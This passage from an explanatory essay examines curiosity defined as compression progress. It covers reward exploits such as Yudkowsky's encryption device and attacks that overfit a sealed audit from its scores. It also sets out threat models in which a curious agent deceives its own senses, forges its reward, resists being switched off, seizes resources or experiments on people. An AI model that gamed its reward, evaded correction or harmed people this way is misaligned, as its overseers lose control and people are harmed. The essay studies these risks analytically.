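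For the 1,000 digits of π, which a 500-bit program can print, the ceiling is somewhere between 2,822 and 3,322 bits. For 1,000 flips of a fair coin, K(D) is almost certainly close to 1,000, so the ceiling is close to zero.

A living agent's record grows, though. If a(t) is the number of bits that the existing compressor needs for the data arriving at step t, and h is the whole record at the end, the bound becomes

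total reward ≤ a(1) + a(2) + … + a(T) − K(h) + constant

This holds at every moment, but it no longer sets a fixed limit, because the right-hand side can rise as long as the agent keeps recording. It rises fastest when the new data look random on arrival but have a very short description. Such data are uncommon in nature, but an agent that can act on the world can make them.

### The encryption device

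Schmidhuber presented his theory on 3 October 2009 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of artificial intelligence, and The New Atlantis (2009) covered the talk live. In the discussion afterwards, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggested that the agent could earn far more reward than it would from science or art by building a device that encrypts streams of 1s and 0s with a secret key and then reveals the key. Yudkowsky retold the exchange in a 2016 talk at Stanford, transcribed in MIRI's *AI Alignment*.

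Suppose the device picks a random 128-bit key, encrypts a million zeros with it and displays the result. If the cipher is good, no practical test can distinguish the display from coin flips, so the agent needs a million bits to record it. Then the device displays the key. The old compressor needs 1,000,128 bits for the whole episode. The new one needs 128 bits for the key and perhaps 30 more to note that the display was a million zeros encrypted with that key. The agent earns about 999,970 bits, or 68 times as much as it earned for the law of falling bodies. (In the first cycle it must also pay for a program that runs the cipher, which might take 10,000 bits.)

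The next cycle uses a new key and gives the same reward. After a thousand cycles, the agent has earned about a billion bits and knows a thousand random keys, each used to encrypt a million zeros. The device works like an endless supply of Schmidhuber's red boxes, which stopped giving reward once the agent had opened them. Unlike in the noisy-television problem, the savings in bits are real.

Other data probably couldn't give the agent much more reward. As long as the compressor can store data raw, each recorded bit can add at most about one bit of possible reward, and encrypted zeros come very close to that limit. An agent that records 100,000 bits per second could earn almost 360 million bits of reward an hour from the device, about a hundred times as much as it would for compressing ordinary vision by an extra 1%.

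Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses the exchange to illustrate a general pattern. A programmer proposes a goal U, thinks of the options that would score well on it, and finds that the best of them, π1, is also good by the programmer's own standard V. Here U is compression gain and π1 is doing art and science. But the agent searches a larger set of options, which includes some π0 with

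E[U | π0] > E[U | π1]  and  E[V | π0] far below E[V | π1]

The encryption device is π0. Arbital suggests that people miss such options because, when they think about how to reach a goal, they tend to look for methods they would also like for other reasons.

Arbital and The New Atlantis both give Yudkowsky's view of what Schmidhuber had claimed. In Arbital's version, Schmidhuber had proposed compression gain as the best and most moral goal for an AI. The New Atlantis describes a talk about human curiosity, art and humour, and mentions no such proposal. Schmidhuber (2007) did postulate that intelligent agents "function or should function" in this way. But *Driven by Compression Progress* recommends compressing the past to any system "interested in achieving future goals", which makes compression a means to those goals. The device is a decisive objection to using compression progress as an agent's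 only goal, but a much weaker objection to the claim that a limited agent with other goals benefits from some curiosity.

### Would the agent see through its own device?

One possible reply is that the agent built the device, so its record already shows what the stream contains. But knowing that the stream is encrypted zeros doesn't help the agent compress it without the key, and trying all 2^128 keys at a trillion per second would take about 10^19 years. The reply does work if the agent chose the key, because a good enough compressor could then use the key as the stream arrived. An agent that wants the reward should therefore let the device draw its keys from a physical source of randomness.

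A better reply starts from Schmidhuber's rule that the old and new compressors must encode the same record, which includes the key by the time they are compared. After a few cycles, the compressor might contain a routine that searches the whole record for keys and tries them on any data that seems random. The old compressor would then compress the record as well as the new one, and the reward would be zero, as it was when the coin learner used Laplace's rule as its compressor.

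So the reward depends on what the designer counts as the compressor. A fixed routine that reads the whole record before encoding it would earn a reward for the device only until it had learned the trick. A predictor that encodes the data in order of arrival would earn one every time, because the old version doesn't know the key when it reaches the encrypted stream, and the new version has stored it. (Today's neural networks would have great trouble learning to decrypt anything, so the objection concerns agents whose compressors can write and run programs.)

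Insisting on the fixed routine would help, but the agent could hide the key differently in each cycle, for example by spelling it backwards or encoding it in the colours of some boxes, so that the old routine missed it. The designer could respond with a more general routine that searches for any pattern. But if a general search counts as part of the compressor, then finding Newton's law doesn't improve the compressor either, and the agent gets no reward for it.

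Decryption also takes computing time, but Schmidhuber's charge for runtime is logarithmic, so it adds little. Printing a million stored bits takes about a million steps. If decrypting them takes ten million, the extra charge is about 3.3 bits. A designer could charge much more per step, but the agent could switch to a faster cipher, and ordinary processors have built-in instructions that decrypt several bits per step. Charging for the time spent looking for patterns would penalize science more than the device, because science needs a long search and the device displays the answer.

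Finally, a sensible agent that also receives external reward might have better things to do than run the device, depending on how much reward the designer assigns to each bit of compression progress. If a million bits are worth 10 units, the same as a meal in the earlier example, each cycle of the device is worth as much as a meal. The law of falling bodies is worth only 0.15 units, so the agent has little reason to look for it. The designer could instead penalize building encryption devices. According to Arbital, the next best option after such a patch is often a similar one that the patch doesn't cover. For example, instead of encrypting zeros, the agent might build a machine that scrambles photographs and later shows how it did so.

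### Pseudorandom data and weighted progress

Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, describes a similar thought experiment and credits it to Steve Rayhawk, who told him about it in 2009. A generator stretches a random seed of n bits into a sequence of 2^n bits. The agent records the sequence without knowing the seed, then looks up the seed and stores that instead. With n = 20, this reduces about a million bits to 20, plus the length of the generator. Increasing n makes the saving arbitrarily large, but Looks remarks that most people would find it very uninteresting.

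His main contribution is to show how much the reward depends on how code length is measured. If only length counts, and the agent may use any program that eventually finishes, learning the seed brings no reward. Without knowing the seed, the agent can write a short program that tries every seed until one reproduces the first few bits of the sequence, and those bits take up about as much space as the seed. If the logarithm of the running time also counts, knowing the seed brings a small reward because it saves the agent that search.

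The same reasoning applies to the 128-bit key. The middle row of the table assumes that trying all the keys takes 128 × 2^128 steps, which adds 135 bits, and that decrypting with the right key takes ten million steps, which adds 23 bits. All the figures exclude the program for the cipher.

| How the agent measures code length | Before it uses the key | After | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only, any program allowed | about 128 bits | about 128 bits | almost none |
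| Length plus log of the runtime, any program allowed | about 263 bits | about 151 bits | about 112 bits |
| Length only, but the program must keep up with incoming data | about 1,000,000 bits | about 128 bits | nearly 1,000,000 bits |

Looks calculates that, under the runtime charge, the reward in his own example is only about log n bits, or about four bits for n = 20. The reward is this small because printing such a long sequence takes nearly as many steps as testing the seeds. This also makes the example fragile, since testing all the 20-bit seeds would take some 21 million steps, which an agent able to record a million bits could probably manage. A 128-bit key doesn't have this weakness.

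Only the bottom row matters in practice, because an agent whose compressor has to keep up with its observations can't try every key. More computing power doesn't solve the problem, since an agent with a faster computer can also use a longer key.

Looks therefore proposes weighted compression progress, in which the designer decides in advance how much different data matter. Saving a bit on faces or on the knowledge in books earns a reward, but saving a bit on a pseudorandom sequence earns none. He admits this is less elegant than the original principle but thinks it may be more practical. He also thinks it describes people better, because their interest in faces and relationships goes well beyond what compressibility would explain.

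Weighting addresses the right problem, because it lets the designer treat some savings as worthless. But it needs a rule for assigning each saved bit to a kind of data, and the agent can exploit that rule. Suppose the device encrypts a book of six million bits instead of a million zeros. Once the agent has the key, an ordinary compressor can reduce the book to about two million bits, so the agent saves four million. If the rule classifies savings by the decrypted content, all four million count as progress on a book. But the agent would have saved nearly as many bits on any other book of the same length, and reading this one in encrypted form first would have taught it nothing more about the book.

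The designer could give encrypted data a weight of zero, but then the agent would earn nothing from an encrypted radio signal that it needed to understand. The weights therefore have to reflect why the agent wants the data as well as what kind of data it is, and at that point they define most of the agent's goal.

### A test the agent can't touch

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, take away the agent's control over the data that determine its reward. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. In this scheme, somebody fixes a set of test examples, the audit, before training begins. The agent may train on anything else it likes, but can't choose, change or inspect the audit. After each update, it receives

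r = E(old model) − E(new model)

where E is the average code length of an audit example. Negative rewards count. The audit never grows, so the rewards telescope, and their total equals the model's improvement on the audit since the start. A million encrypted zeros earn nothing unless learning to decrypt them also helps with the audit.

In theory, the audit is a whole distribution of possible examples. In practice it is a panel of n examples, which may be unrepresentative. Let Δ be the largest difference, over all the models that the agent could reach, between the average code length on the panel and the true average. Mittal and Gupta prove that

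total reward ≤ true improvement + 2Δ

The panel can overstate the total improvement by at most 2Δ, however long training lasts, because only the first and last models remain in the sum. At worst, it makes the first model look Δ worse than it is and the last one look Δ better.

If the agent can only reach N models, all fixed independently of the panel, and no example can cost more than R, then with probability at least 1 − δ

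Δ ≤ R √( ln(2N/δ) / 2n )

With N = 1,000, R = 4.6, a 5% risk of error and a panel of 512 examples, Δ is at most 0.47 and the allowance is 0.94. (These are natural units of about 1.44 bits each.) A panel a hundred times as large would reduce the allowance to 0.09. For a neural network that could memorise the entire panel, the formula gives no useful limit.

Mittal and Gupta then broke the conditions one at a time, mostly with models trained on puzzles in which the task is to transform a grid of coloured cells:

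| Condition broken | Apparent progress | True progress |
|---|---|---|
| Negative rewards replaced with zero | 1.42 | −0.07 |
| Progress measured on data the agent selects | 29 to 30 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Model trained directly on a 24-example panel | 2.39 | −1.50 |

As the middle row shows, a model can improve on the data it is currently studying while getting worse at everything else, so it matters which data the agent uses to measure its progress. Schmidhuber's full formula would account for some of this loss, because it retests the compressor on the whole record and subtracts what the agent has forgotten. It wouldn't stop the agent from adding worthless data to that record.

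### Guessing the answers from the scores

An agent can overfit the panel without seeing it. It makes a small change to its model, asks for the new score, keeps the change if the score has improved, and tries again. Some of the changes it keeps are real improvements, but others raise the score only because of chance features of this panel.

Mittal and Gupta allowed an attacker 8,000 such queries on a panel of 200 examples. The attacker's apparent progress exceeded its true progress by 3.24, almost twice the theoretical allowance of 1.64, and the gap exceeded the allowance in all 20 runs. This is consistent with the theorem, because the 1.64 figure is for 8,000 models fixed in advance, with a 5% risk of error. The attacker chose each model using earlier scores, so the set of models it could reach was much larger.

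Several known defences kept the attacker below the allowance. Scoring each query on a fresh sample reduced the excess to 1.37. Rounding the scores, reporting only clear improvements on the best score so far, and giving a single score at the end each reduced it to zero. A large enough panel also stopped the attacker, which won every run with 800 examples or fewer and none with 3,200 or more.

But these results measure only the attacker's success. A defence that hides small changes in the score also hides small real improvements, and an agent that learns gradually may make few large ones. A single score given at the end can't guide exploration. So a designer would also need to know how much of the reward for real learning remains under each defence.

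The protected reward was only a modest guide to what to study. Mittal and Gupta gave a model 24 families of learnable puzzles and eight families of random noise, and used different rewards to decide which family it should practise next. They then measured its accuracy on the learnable puzzles:

| How the next family was chosen | Accuracy | Share of practice spent on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learnable families only, as a best case | 39.1% | 0% |
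| Progress on the audit | 38.7% | 21.9% |
| At random | 37.6% | 25.0% |
| Random network distillation | 37.1% | 25.1% |
| Forward-model error in learned features | 34.7% | 17.9% |
| Prediction error | 33.8% | 50.4% |

Audit progress came closest to the best case, but it beat random choice by only about one percentage point. It spent 21.9% of its practice on noise, which is not much better than chance, since a quarter of the families were noise. Mittal and Gupta concede that the lead in accuracy is narrow and point to the share of practice spent on noise as the more robust difference. That is true of the comparison with prediction error, but forward-model error in learned features spent less practice on noise than audit progress did and still produced a less accurate model.

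### What a sealed test gives up

Better engineering can deal with clipped rewards, memorised panels and leaked scores, but it can't determine which examples belong in the audit. An agent earns nothing for learning about the encryption device because nobody put the device's output in the audit. The same is true of any other subject the designer left out, unless learning about it happens to help with something in the audit. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that an audit may not cover everything people care about, and describe their result as a condition on measurement, not a guarantee of safety.

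The reward also runs out. A fixed audit offers a limited total reward, so an agent that has mastered it has no reason to go on exploring. The designer could replace the panel from time to time, and each new panel would add a limited amount of reward. But somebody other than the agent would have to choose the new examples. If the agent could influence the choice, it could fill the next panel with encrypted zeros and collect the reward once it got the keys.

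Under these conditions the reward is hardly intrinsic any more. Schmidhuber's agent tests its compressor on its own experience, so it can earn a reward for a regularity that nobody else has noticed. An agent with a sealed audit is tested on data that somebody else chose. It could discover a new law of physics and earn nothing, because whoever chose the data didn't know there was anything to discover and so included no measurements of it.

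## How would a powerful agent driven by compression progress behave?

Unlike Mittal and Gupta's agent, which has to do well on data that somebody else chose, Schmidhuber's agent chooses its own. If it were much more capable than people, nobody could easily stop it from getting the data it chose. Some people find this prospect reassuring because they expect a curious machine to want people around.

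When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in 2023, he said he wanted a "maximally curious" AI that would try to understand the universe. He expected it to favour people because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming an AI with morality, since somebody would have to decide whose morality to use, and the AI might end up with the opposite of the morality it was given. Scott Alexander's essay *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) quotes him at length.

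Schmidhuber also expects AIs to find people interesting, but not for ever. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he says that AIs smarter than people will be "super interested in us" as long as they don't understand life and civilisation, but will later care more about one another and move into space. He explains in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber* episode that anybody loses interest in things they understand. He has since said that such machines will want to study their origins and will prefer protecting living things to harming them.

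### From interesting to safe

The hopeful argument has three steps:

1. A curious agent seeks data from which it can still learn.
2. People and other living things are a better source of such data than anything the agent could put in their place.
3. The agent will therefore keep them alive and let them flourish.

Musk doesn't define curiosity, so compression progress may not be what he had in mind. But it is an exact definition, and it makes the first step true for any controller that can predict its compressor's progress. The second step depends on whether the agent can still save more bits by studying people than by using the same land, energy and recording time for something else. The third step also requires the assumption that the most informative people are healthy and free.

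### Why the interest might not last

Schmidhuber's forecast follows from his theory, because an agent gets no further reward from data once it has learned to compress them as well as it can. Alexander points out that scientists have occasionally built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen. Once they found out, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

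A defender can reply that people keep producing new songs, theories and ways of life. Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect subjects such as biology to offer new regularities at every level of detail, and human culture may be similar. This is a good reply to the claim that the agent's interest must run out, but people would also have to compete with everything else the agent could study or build. No source can give much more than one bit of reward per recorded bit. The encryption device comes close to that limit, but people can't because much of what they do is already predictable and some of the rest will always be noise.

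Alexander anticipates this without using Schmidhuber's formula. He suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity are best satisfied by something people would find very boring. His example is random noise. Noise wouldn't tempt an agent rewarded for compression progress, but the encryption device would. He also imagines an AI that concludes fingerprint growth is the most complex thing about people, and so grows a trillion fingers in vats.

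### Experiments and specimens

Even if people were the best data available, the agent might treat them badly. Alexander writes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but "this rarely ends well for the fruit ...". An agent might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or dissect a few thousand people and simulate the rest. Compression progress gives it a reason to intervene, because a healthy person's ordinary week mostly repeats the last one, while starvation or isolation may reveal regularities that are new to the compressor.

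Schmidhuber's agent also stores its whole record in raw form, so it could keep looking for patterns in human behaviour after the humans were gone. If a scan contained everything the agent expected to learn from a person, Schmidhuber's formula would give it no reason to keep the person. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar objection to xAI's plan. It argues that happy, healthy and free humans are an inefficient way to produce truths, so a superintelligence that valued truth above all else would be lethal.

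The best reply to these objections is that destruction is irreversible, and the agent can seldom be sure it has learned everything it can from a source. A rainforest that seemed fully understood might become informative again after a discovery in chemistry, so an agent that plans far ahead should use some resources to preserve it. But a seed bank could serve the same purpose. Similarly, the argument gives the agent a reason to keep some people, or very good records of them, but it hardly requires keeping all eight billion alive and free to live as they please.

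Schmidhuber argues that AIs will have little reason to fight over Earth. He told The Hindu that space has a billion times more sunlight. That is about right, since Earth intercepts roughly one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so an agent would lose almost nothing by leaving Earth alone. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he adds that being smarter than ants doesn't lead people to kill them, and that all the ants together still weigh about as much as all the people.

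An agent would give up little sunlight by sparing people, but if it gives no weight to them, it will still take a small gain over none. It would also start on Earth, where the nearest materials and power stations are. It could harm people without sharing any of their goals, just as a builder destroys an ants' nest because he needs the site. Schmidhuber says that conflict comes from shared goals, which is why frogs mostly compete with frogs, but he concedes in the same interview that people have accidentally exterminated many species.

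He was less reassuring in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, where he says that attempts to ensure that all AIs are provably friendly "seem doomed". He expects users to give AIs many different goals, some in conflict with human goals, and physical resources to determine which AIs multiply. If he is right, a curious AI that spared people would also have to compete successfully with AIs that didn't.

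It is also difficult to make an AI curious in the intended sense. Alexander supposes that trainers reward an AI whenever it acts curious, and it learns to explore jungles and icy moons. But it may have learned to want knowledge of every atom in the solar system. An empty solar system would satisfy that goal, because it would contain nothing for the AI to be wrong about. Compression progress wouldn't reward an empty solar system, but the trainers can't easily tell from the AI's behaviour which goal it has learned.

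### Agents that want only knowledge

The closest mathematical results concern ideal agents that seek information. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau replaced AIXI's external reward with the sole aim of exploring its world. The agent assigns a prior probability to every program that might be its environment, then tries to rule out as much of that probability as it can. Orseau proved that, for certain planning horizons, the agent's behaviour approaches the best possible for this aim. In MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), he explains that such an agent doesn't have to choose between exploring and collecting reward, because exploring is its only aim.

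The 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments. Suppose eight environments are equally likely, and only two of them predict what the agent sees next. That observation had a probability of 1/4, so its surprise is 2 bits. The information gain is also 2 bits, because the agent has narrowed eight possibilities to two. The agent can therefore gain information by seeking surprise when nothing is random. Surprise and information gain no longer match when there are random events such as coin flips, and Orseau admits that his first agent might stare at a detuned television forever.

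He solved this problem with Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013). They made information gain the agent's goal and allowed any environment whose probabilities a program can compute. They show that the new agent doesn't mistake noise for information and avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps. It also learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. *AIXIjs* (2017) tested both designs in a simulated grid with a noisy tile beside the starting point. Two agents that sought surprising observations stayed to watch the tile, while the one that sought information gain ignored it and explored.

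An agent that seeks information gain can run out of things to learn. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) note that only a finite amount of information is available to an agent whose prior has finite entropy. (The coin of unknown bias had no such limit because its bias could take a continuous range of values.) Compression progress isn't limited in this way as long as new data keep arriving. Once an information-seeker understands the encryption device, each new random key is only noise to it, but Schmidhuber's agent can earn a reward for every key.

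Compression progress can also reward delay. Schmidhuber's 2010 controller can influence when learning happens, and an agent that discovers the law of falling bodies late earns far more reward because it has more data to compress. A far-sighted controller might therefore postpone a discovery it expected to make and first record more of the relevant data. It might observe people for centuries without trying to understand them. That would keep them alive, but the agent would choose the conditions they lived in.

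### Would the agent deceive itself?

A powerful agent could also interfere with its own inputs. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a "delusion box", which can run any program the agent chooses on its observations before they reach it. They compare four ideal agents with unlimited computing power:

| Agent | What it seeks | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
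| Reinforcement-learning | A high reward signal | Sets the signal to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations showing that it has reached a goal | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions | Feeds itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out possible environments | Avoids using it constantly |

The reinforcement learner starts using the box by the time it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − r) to the box existing, where r is the average reward it expects without the box. If r is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the threshold is two thirds. The knowledge-seeker gains nothing from the box, because it already knows what its own program will show it.

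Ring and Orseau present these results as informal arguments, not full proofs, and conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for a general AI. Orseau told MIRI that knowledge may be the only non-trivial goal an agent can't fake, though he wasn't certain. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* describes an alternative in which an agent defines its goal in terms of its learned model of the world instead of its raw observations. If the model is accurate, the agent gains nothing by deceiving its own senses.

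Compression progress gives only partial protection, because a limited compressor can fail to predict the output of a program that the agent itself chose. If the box displayed digits of π, the compressor might store them all at first and find the short program only later. The agent would then have made real compression progress on data it fed itself.

A more serious problem is that Schmidhuber's controller is a reinforcement learner, so it maximises a number that another part of the agent sends it. The delusion box can't change that number, because it alters only observations, but an agent able to rewrite its own software could set the number directly and stop compressing. To prevent this, a designer would have to make the agent value the bits it has actually saved, according to its model of itself, and ignore any reward signal it has forged.

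### When thorough exploration becomes fatal

Cohen and colleagues study agents that maximise external reward and are asymptotically optimal. In any computable environment, such an agent's expected future reward eventually approaches the best achievable from its situation at the time. This standard is modest because an agent stuck in a trap meets it if no other policy would do better there.

Even so, an agent must try everything to meet the standard. Suppose it has pressed a button nine times and plans never to press it again. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the real one so far, but gives the maximum reward forever after the tenth press. The agent would fail in that environment, so it must press again to meet the standard. The same argument applies to the eleventh press, and to any computable sequence of actions that the agent keeps having the chance to carry out.

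If one such sequence has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent meeting this standard will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or be incapacitated, meaning that it permanently loses any recognisable opportunity to bring about its own destruction. The proof assumes that the real environment never lets the agent approach maximum reward for ever, but the result holds without this assumption for the asymptotically optimal agents designed so far.

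The theorem holds for any event, including harm to others, so if such an agent keeps having a recognisable chance of killing everyone on Earth, it will eventually do so.

But the danger comes from the guarantee of optimality, which a curious agent need not have. AIXI has no such guarantee, and it can stop exploring. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but that time may never come. At first, trying the second action raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. After a failure at step 100, the chance that the action will ever give a reward is below 1%, and another attempt is worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying it. An ideal controller for compression progress would also explore only while the expected savings in bits justified the risk, but it might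 still take a terrible risk with people if it expected to save enough bits.

### Time, memory and power

Schmidhuber's agent earns no reward after it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off even though it doesn't value survival for its own sake. It can earn at most about one bit of reward per recorded bit, so an agent that records 100,000 bits per second for a billion seconds, or 32 years, can earn about 10^14 bits. Switching it off halfway would halve that limit, while doubling its lifespan or the capacity of its sensors would double it. Alexander notes that Musk could tell an obedient AI to stop if its experiments went wrong, but would lose control of one whose only goal was curiosity.

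Ring and Orseau reach a related result for agents whose code the environment can rewrite. Under certain conditions, a reinforcement learner with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its code unchanged. The knowledge-seeker also protects its code, because it needs its intelligence to choose experiments, but staying intact isn't enough to achieve its goal. If Schmidhuber's agent can't forge its reward, it should likewise protect itself but still take some risks to get new data.

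It would also seek more resources of almost every kind. Its raw record keeps growing, so each test of a new compressor takes longer. Extra computing power allows a wider search for short programs, and more sensors provide more to compress. organism.earth's *All quotes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's* includes his prediction that AIs will spread through the solar system, the galaxy and eventually the visible universe. An agent maximising compression progress over a long life would have good reason to expand like this, but one that planned only a few minutes ahead would have little reason to seize a power station.

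### How other goals change the picture

Curiosity needn't be the agent's only goal. Schmidhuber describes a controller that pursues interesting data when there is no external reward or when it doesn't know how to get more of it. If the external reward penalized harm to people and always took priority over curiosity, the agent wouldn't knowingly hurt them to compress its data better. This protection would come from the external reward, so the designer would still have to specify what counts as harm.

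Adding the two rewards is riskier. Suppose the penalty for harming someone is a million units and every 100,000 bits saved earn one unit. Any experiment that saves more than 100 billion bits then outweighs the penalty. At 100,000 bits per second, the encryption device could supply that many in about 12 days, so the agent would rather hurt someone than lose the device for two weeks. A cap on the total curiosity reward would solve this problem, but the agent's behavior would then depend mostly on its other goals.

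Curiosity can also fade as the agent learns. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes Inq, an agent that maximises external reward but explores more often when it expects to learn more, so it explores less as it has less left to learn. But Inq is asymptotically optimal, so the danger theorem applies to it.

Cohen and colleagues therefore propose Mentee, an agent that explores by handing control to a mentor, possibly a human. The more information Mentee expects to gain, the more likely it is to defer. They prove that it eventually gets at least as much reward as its mentor would and defers less and less often. The proof assumes that Mentee's planning horizon stays bounded and that its hypotheses include both the true environment and the mentor's policy. In a simple simulation with traps and a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both the mentor and existing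 asymptotically optimal agents.

Mentee's curiosity determines when it asks for help, and the mentor decides what is safe to try. Safety therefore depends on the mentor's judgement, and Mentee can still do harm if its external reward is badly chosen. Whoever chooses the reward and the mentor still has to decide whose morality to program, a question Musk hoped curiosity would avoid.
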